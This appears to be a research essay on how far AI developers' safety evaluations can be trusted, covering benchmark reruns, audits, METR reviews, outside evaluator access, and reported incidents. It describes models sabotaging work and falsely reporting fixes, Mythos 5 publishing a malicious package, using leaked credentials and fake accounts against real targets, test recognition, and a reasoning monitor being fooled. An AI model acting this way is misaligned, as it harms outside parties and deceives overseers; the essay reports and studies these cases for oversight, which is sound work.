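These grades are a useful summary of expert opinion, but they don't measure the quality of the tests. The institute assumes that companies' reports are truthful because it can't check them, and it acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A company that tests carefully but discloses little could get a worse grade than one that writes well about mediocre tests. The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and one indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until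 it is proven safe. OpenAI's small drop from C+ to C could partly reflect the two new indicators or the new member of the panel.

A report can also mislead by giving results from only one stage of a model's development. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argued that companies should report dangerous abilities both before and after they add safeguards. Of the models they reviewed, mostly from 2024, only OpenAI's o1 came with detailed results for both. Anthropic reported on versions of Claude that rarely refused requests, and Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. For Llama 3.1, Meta said only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities".

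Their own tests show why one result isn't enough. The researchers measured how much four models knew about potentially dangerous chemistry, and how often the models complied with realistic requests for help with chemical weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, answering 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the requests and o1 with less than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but answered only 45% correctly. A reader would need the compliance rates to see the danger of GPT-4o, and the knowledge scores to see how much more harm o1 could do than Gemini 1.5 Pro if its safeguards failed.

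### Comparing company scores with independent ones

A more direct check is to rerun the same benchmark. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the GPQA science test, using the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Company's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
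| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But its standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the test could only detect exaggerations of about 4 to 6 points or more. Epoch AI also included Mistral Large, but Mistral hadn't published its own score for that model.

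Six of the companies' seven scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that average is about 2 points either way, so the true bias could be zero or as high as about 3 points. This is good evidence against gross inflation on this benchmark, but 3 points may be enough to overtake a rival.

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a larger comparison, found a bigger gap. It matched 194 pairs of company and independent scores for the same model and benchmark, using data up to March 2026. The companies' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points according to SPAR, the research fellowship that supported the project. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

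It is hard to know how much weight to put on this figure. An AI model did much of the matching, and the project's own audit listed 27 problems with the method. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5. More importantly, the researchers graded pairs by whether their settings matched, and the lowest of the three grades covers pairs whose settings are known to differ, so a gap in one of those pairs might have nothing to do with exaggeration.

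Differences in settings can easily explain a gap of 5 points. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 76.3% in OpenAI's test and 68% with Epoch AI's scaffold. Outside testers can also make a model look worse than it is. Epoch AI found that some services that host open models cut answers short or return errors, which count as failures if the tester doesn't notice. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one agent benchmark between its own interface and a standard one.

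Reuel, Chim and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had measured the same thing. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. The researchers don't report whose scores were higher, so this shows that scores from different sources are hard to compare, but not that developers inflate theirs.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that, to separate the two explanations, an outside auditor could run each benchmark once with the company's preferred tools and once with standard ones, and publish both scores. If the company had reported 80%, and the auditor got 79% with the company's tools and 71% with the standard ones, 8 points of the 9-point gap between the reported and standard scores would come from the difference in tools and 1 from bias or luck.

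In all these comparisons, companies want high scores and outsiders can rerun the questions after release, so a company that exaggerates is likely to get caught. Tests for weapons knowledge or deception are often private, and a company may prefer low scores on them. So evidence that companies report GPQA scores accurately does little to show that they try hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities.

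### The comparison with drug trials

Medical researchers have much more data on what happens when a company tests its own product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

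| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' conclusions were also less likely to match their results.

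The usual checks of a study's quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients randomly, and better at blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other possible sources of bias that the reviewers suggested, including how sponsors frame the question, design the study, choose which results to publish and word the conclusions. Part of the difference may not be bias, since companies probably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

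More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding.

Like a sponsor of medical research, an AI company chooses the questions, runs the tests and writes the conclusions, so an inspector who checked only whether it ran each test properly might miss the bias. Medicine has protections that AI testing mostly lacks. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* mentions mandatory registers of studies and stricter limits on conflicts of interest. If sponsors' results are biased even with these rules, there is little reason to expect AI companies to do better without them.

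The comparison with drug trials is also weaker because anyone with a modest budget can rerun many AI benchmarks within days of a release, while repeating a drug trial may take years. This probably keeps companies more honest about what their models can do. For safety tests, the closest medical equivalent is the result on harms, for which the review has only four papers and a confidence interval that includes no effect. The drug evidence is a good reason to expect some bias in AI companies' results, but it doesn't justify lowering them by 27% to correct for it.

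### The case for developers' own tests

The strongest argument for letting developers test their own models is that outsiders may test them badly because they have less access. A company can use the model before it has safeguards, examine versions from different stages of training and search the training data. Bowen and colleagues had none of this access, so they estimated dangerous abilities with chemistry questions harmless enough for the finished models to answer. OpenAI can replay private conversations to predict a new model's failures, and Anthropic can use inspection tools that it trained on its own models.

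Developers also tend to have the most computing power and the most experience with their models. This matters most when testing for dangerous abilities, where a poorly run test gives a falsely reassuring result. If using the wrong interface can lower a model's score by 23 points, an outsider could easily conclude that a model is harmless when its own engineers would have found otherwise. The Future of Life Institute, a critic of the industry, credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and deceptive scheming. A company can also test throughout training, before its own staff rely on the model, and can start fixing a fault the day it is found.

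Companies have reasons to be truthful, too. Customers notice when a model performs much worse than its published scores. Many companies also face legal obligations. The Future of Life Institute lists the EU, California and New York rules and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, though some of these have yet to take effect. A company that concealed a danger could face lawsuits and bad publicity if its model later hurt someone.

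This pressure doesn't always lead to more disclosure, because a company that never runs a test can't be accused of ignoring the result. Reuel and colleagues found that developers reported least in areas where bad results could harm their reputation or attract regulators. The researchers suggest legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith.

Companies do publish damaging findings about their own models. Kili Technology describes an April 2026 safety report in which Meta disclosed how often its Muse Spark model mentioned that it was probably being tested. The model did so in 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0% on Meta's internal tests. Meta also included Apollo Research's finding that this was the highest rate of test recognition it had seen. Google disclosed, in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the small training run in which penalties led a model to leave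 more of its hacks unmentioned. Anthropic reported that its own audit had missed a planted fault. Outsiders probably wouldn't have discovered Google's or Anthropic's finding.

This record shows that companies sometimes publish bad news, but not what share of it they publish. A company that publishes five embarrassing findings may have only those five, or it may have 50. Some bad news also does a company very little harm. A report that a model is dangerously good at hacking may worry regulators, but customers also learn from it that the model is very capable.

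Developers' access and skill are good reasons for them to run tests, but they can do so without deciding afterwards which results count. Before testing, a company could register which version it will test, how much effort it will put in, when it will stop and which results it will publish. It would keep its advantages in access, computing power and skill, and readers could see where it had departed from the plan. Registration wouldn't stop a company from choosing easy tests, but outsiders could object to the choice before they knew the result.

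## Cases in which a developer's tests were checked

It is much harder to check a company's judgement that its model is safe than to rerun a public benchmark, but a few people have tried since 2025. Most of their work concerns Anthropic, partly because it has allowed more checks than its rivals have.

### Anthropic's test of its own audit

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, produce training data and help assess new models. A model trying to harm the company could plant bugs or spoil experiments, which might make the next generation of models less safe. According to METR (2025), which reviewed Anthropic's case, the company argued in 2025 that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Part of its evidence was the alignment audit it runs before releasing a model. In January 2026 Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether that audit would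 detect a model that sabotages the company's work.

Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. The sabotage-trained versions deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when a task involved Anthropic, and mostly behaved normally otherwise. In one transcript, a sabotage-trained version was assigned to repair a crashing program that checks other models' output for signs of deception. The model changed the program to stop checking for deception, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

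The researchers ran Petri, the automated red-teaming software, with the settings Anthropic uses for real releases, and got about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He got all five right, which coin tosses would do about 3% of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

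Petri alone would have caught only one saboteur. The other two had also produced incriminating transcripts, including some in which they said they meant to sabotage the company. Petri almost always flagged these transcripts individually, but they did not stand out in its averages or overall summary. For example, if a harmless model averages 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour over 2,000 transcripts, a saboteur that scores 10 instead of 2 on ten transcripts, and the same on the rest, averages 2.04. That difference is too small to notice, but someone who reads the highest-scoring transcripts first will find all ten almost immediately. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs in roughly this way.

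Anthropic therefore has good reason to keep a person in the audit, and some reason to think the audit would catch a model that made no effort to hide. But Bowman was an employee and one of the paper's authors, and he knew he was looking for saboteurs. The researchers also hadn't trained the models to avoid detection. They expect it would be much harder to catch a model that just did slightly worse work, because each transcript would look like an honest mistake. The audit did miss a less obvious planted fault, the one that appeared only after several sessions with a shared memory file.

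### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes judgements about how far AI can automate its research. In February 2026 it concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

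METR checked the argument using Anthropic's report and some non-public material. In its original review, published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer out of 16, or 6% of the total, as a "no".

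METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests of the model. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR's agreement is not enough to count this case as a success for Anthropic, because a company that reaches the right conclusion from weak evidence may reach the wrong one next time.

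In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less definite in a private version that METR could read. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

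METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Both descriptions are true, but someone who read only the public version could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3.

The wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

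### How much METR could establish from inside

METR published its own estimate alongside that review, on 5 November. Its team had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They then estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

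| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other plausible ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The benchmarks alone are therefore consistent with either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling of speed. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Its overall judgement also depended on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

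The access still changed the estimate, which rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added scores from recent internal models, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to take those scores from Anthropic and was mostly checking how the company interpreted its data, rather than whether the data were right. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

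METR's findings cast further doubt on staff surveys. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and progress could be much slower than the polls suggest. Suppose a ten-day project consists of five days of coding and five days of waiting for a training run. If the coding becomes 12 times faster, the researcher feels 12 times faster, but the project still takes 5.4 days, so it finishes less than twice as fast.

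Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't show that METR's assessment caused the announcement.

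### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each relaxed some of its usual filters for the other, but neither handed over its weights, so the tests were behavioural. Both published their findings that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already judged fit for release, were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions but also got more wrong. In response to the findings about its models, OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released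 after the tests.

A rival developer has the skill to run these tests well and no obvious reason to overlook a competitor's faults, though it might be lenient if the competitor is about to publish a report on the rival's models. Each company had also developed its tests while working on its own models, so it may have already fixed the faults those tests were best at finding. Using the results to rank the two companies is therefore risky. The finding about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is more useful because it concerns specific behaviour that OpenAI could check for itself.

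### How Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic then searched its own records of hacking tests, about 141,000 transcripts. On 30 July it announced that its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems in three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a contractor had left the test environment connected by mistake.

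The worst of these incidents involved Mythos 5, whose task was to find a piece of secret data in a fictional company's network. It registered an account with PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all apparently belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its access credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database.

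Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. Six weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

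By then, its researchers had tested Mythos 5 on parts of the transcript, sometimes after changing the text:

| What the researchers showed Mythos 5 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The result of each step by itself, without the rest of the transcript | It judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but in the incident it had clearly said so at only about 1% of steps |
| Hints that the target was real, just before it committed to the upload | It mentioned that possibility 88% of the time instead of 11%, but carried on about as often |
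| A line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| A reminder to stay within the task's limits, immediately before its next step | It stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |

Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, but once it had started on a plan, it tended to explain away evidence that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the model's willingness to continue anyway reckless. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was dishonest.

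Anthropic also inspected the model's activations. It used natural language autoencoders and a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The readings were weak evidence that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Anthropic says it generally trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is slightly awkward, since the company had drawn a wrong conclusion from written reasoning in July. Most of the evidence for its new view came from editing the text and watching what the model did next, which is behavioural testing. An outside evaluator could do the same with the full transcript and permission to restart the model partway through.

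### Whether earlier tests had shown such conduct

Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults before. Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for passwords, and Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. But the company acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything as serious as the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and that could not be solved within the permitted limits.

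The developer has since added such an exercise to its tests. It also checked whether its monitors would have noticed the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A separate monitor that reads written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

A new test based on a known incident can show whether later models repeat it. In Anthropic's recreation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. How much the newer models have improved is uncertain, because they took harmful action only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated. It is hard to know whether they would do the same on the real internet.

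### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, had trouble with the same model. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of them. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

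Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of 43 runs. If those 43 are among the 122, the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models combined.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute acknowledged these choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Outside evaluators can evidently run badly isolated tests as easily as developers' contractors can. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*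 (2026) describes extensive work since then to improve the institute's security and monitoring.

The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. They found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In July it had explained similar behaviour as a misunderstanding, so by October it had moved much closer to the harsher interpretation.

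The institute's results also support Anthropic's September analysis. The two organisations studied different incidents with separate experiments, so the findings they share are unlikely to be a quirk of one transcript or one team's methods. In both analyses, evidence that the targets were real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did, and a direct statement or instruction worked far better.

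According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that the newer Claude models attacked less, but they disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt.

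Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has described the situation as simulated. This seems right, at least for models like Mythos 5, which described the real internet as simulated.

### Who would have found out

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. They support a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would establish licensed organisations to check companies' safety work. Their argument about disclosure is strongest for Anthropic's incidents, which nobody detected when they happened. It is weaker for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity and could have reported it. The UK institute discovered and published its incident itself.

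Anthropic's disclosure was also incomplete at first, although there is no sign that it was hiding anything. Its July search missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while collecting material for METR to examine. They showed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The company found no other cases as serious as these four.

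Preparing for the outside investigation thus led Anthropic to find an incident before METR had read any transcripts. A company that expects outsiders to look through its files has a reason to check them more carefully itself. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluators at least eight weeks, wide access to transcripts and permission to talk to staff about confidential matters.

### Whether outside findings change anything

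These cases suggest that companies respond when someone checks their work. Anthropic added tests, changed its explanation of the incidents and was expected to correct a report. A much larger study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, was less encouraging. Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, then looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the findings.

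| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

The companies publicly documented an adequate response to only 14% of the significant-risk findings. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

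The study probably understates how often companies act. It counted a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company publicly credited the outside finding. If a company fixed a fault without mentioning who found it, the researchers would have recorded no response. If companies did act on half of the other 154 findings without giving credit, the share they acted on would be 57% rather than 14%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. This is a problem because an evaluator who can't tell whether a company fixed a fault doesn't know whether to test for it again.

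A company's response may also be genuine but inadequate. The company may add a test for the exact behaviour that an evaluator reported, as Anthropic did after its own incidents, and still miss the next unexpected one. Checking for this would require looking for new failures after the fix, but the study counts only what companies announced.

### What a handful of cases can support

The Mythos 5 case alone shows that a leading company's pre-release audit does not always warn of serious misbehaviour. The cases also show specific ways a developer's assessment can go wrong, such as averaging results in a way that hides the evidence, trusting a model's account of its own beliefs, or relying on a survey of 16 people. Other companies could check their own work for these mistakes even without knowing how common they are.

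The cases can't show how often developers' conclusions are wrong, because they weren't chosen at random. Some came to light because something had gone badly wrong, which makes companies look worse than they are. Others happened because a company agreed to let outsiders check its tests, and companies may be more willing to do so when they expect a good result. There is no reason to expect these opposite biases to cancel out.

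For the same reason, Anthropic's frequent appearance here does not show that its tests are worse than other companies'. If two companies were equally careful and every check had a 30% chance of finding an embarrassing mistake, a company that allowed ten checks should expect three such findings. A company that allowed only one check would probably have none, and would look better because it had been less open.

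Even Anthropic decides which checks its models undergo. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September the company for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without sending it to the institute. Whatever the reason, outsiders lost a chance to compare the new model with its predecessor before the new one was released.

A random sample would be much more informative. An outside body could list the safety conclusions in every company's system cards for a year, pick 30 at random, and investigate each one with the same level of access. If all 30 held up, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10% on the share of conclusions that were wrong. Many could still be wrong, but the cases so far can't support any such bound.

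## How much outside evaluators can see and how independent they are

Checking 30 randomly chosen safety conclusions would require every company to open its models and records on the same terms, which companies have not agreed to do. Each company negotiates separately with each evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the public rarely sees these contracts, which determine what an evaluator can test, how long it has and what it may say afterwards.

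### What evaluators were getting in 2025

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, METR seemed to have had no special access since then, although many people assumed that the arrangement had continued.

By late 2025 outside testing was more common. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies, using their documents and their answers to a survey:

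| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous testing before release | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions of the model | Not stated | Anthropic could review and redact |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without filters or training to refuse | 2–3 weeks | OpenAI approved reports on unreleased versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model with its filters off | 3–5 weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
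| xAI, Grok 4 | A version without filters or training to refuse | Over 5 weeks | xAI could review and redact |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without filters or training to refuse | Not stated | Evaluators could publish after release without approval |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | – | – |

None of the eight developers reported giving an outside evaluator a model's weights or activations, or permission to fine-tune it. However, evaluators didn't need permission for models with public weights, such as GLM-4.6.

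The table relies heavily on what companies said about themselves, and generous terms for evaluators don't guarantee good tests. Z.ai and xAI look better in the table than in the institute's safety grades. xAI didn't name its evaluators, and Z.ai's evaluator was an academy that belongs to a Chinese government ministry.

Three weeks is also a short time to test a very large model for several kinds of danger. A team of four would have 480 working hours. The UK AI Security Institute's investigators spent 240 hours looking only for sandbagging in five much smaller models, and still ran out of time to fine-tune one of them properly.

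Outside testing can also come too late. OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during such internal use, long before release. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did it at a much earlier stage of development than the one at which outsiders usually get a model.

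Apollo Research also has evidence that evaluators with limited access can miss a problem. In its experiment, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of cases, but the rate rose to 24.2% when the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning. An evaluator who could only send prompts could not have made this comparison.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal:

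| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they can examine | Internal tools and information, on terms Anthropic calls employee-like | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A few models with their full written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
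| What they can publish | Their results, though Anthropic can require some redactions | Two reports, after OpenAI requests any redactions | A report on released models only, after OpenAI requests any redactions |

The figure for METR's team comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

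*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, which is a serious limit if Apollo is right about the risks of internal use. It will give its full findings to OpenAI's overseers, through a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

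Rules about evaluators' conversations with a developer's staff may matter as much as rules about access to its models. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish that only if it established the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. NPR reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots.

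OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

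Apart from Goodfire's work, these arrangements show little sign of internal inspection. Neither the access OpenAI lists for Apollo nor Transluce's published terms include activations or fine-tuning. The new programmes have therefore mostly expanded outside-the-box access. Evaluators can now read far more about how a company trains and monitors its models, but most still judge a model by what it writes.

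### How to allow inspection without giving away the weights

Companies have good reasons to be careful about outside access. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, warns that it can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. If a model's weights are stolen, the company can't undo the theft, and the thief could train the model to stop refusing requests. Evaluators make security mistakes too, as the UK institute's badly isolated hacking test showed.

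With "de facto white-box" access, an evaluator could send instructions such as "run this probe on layer 40" through a restricted interface without receiving the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the interface lets out at most 10 megabytes a day, copying them through it would take 100,000 days, or about 270 years.

The same limit would stop evaluators from copying activations to their own computers. If one layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for each fragment of text, a transcript of 10,000 fragments produces 200 megabytes from that layer alone. The analysis would have to run on the company's computers, and evaluators would take away only the results. This is workable, but evaluators would then need a way to check that those computers are running the right model.

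A secure room on the company's premises makes it easier to share documents and talk to staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It suggests having an AI summarise any material too sensitive even for that. This could be a problem if the only AI allowed to read the files is the company's own, since it might be the model under investigation.

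Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret from developers, who could otherwise train a model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "mutual privacy" for the problem of protecting both the evaluator's secrets and the developer's. Google DeepMind has tried one approach, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as using cryptographically secure environments. In principle, each side can load encrypted material into a sealed computer that releases only the agreed results. This suits a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended inspection, in which the evaluator uses each finding to decide what to look at next.

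Legal duties can protect confidential information where technical safeguards don't. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body that could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. It also recommends legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. The NTIA notes that these researchers risk legal claims for breaking a company's terms of service.

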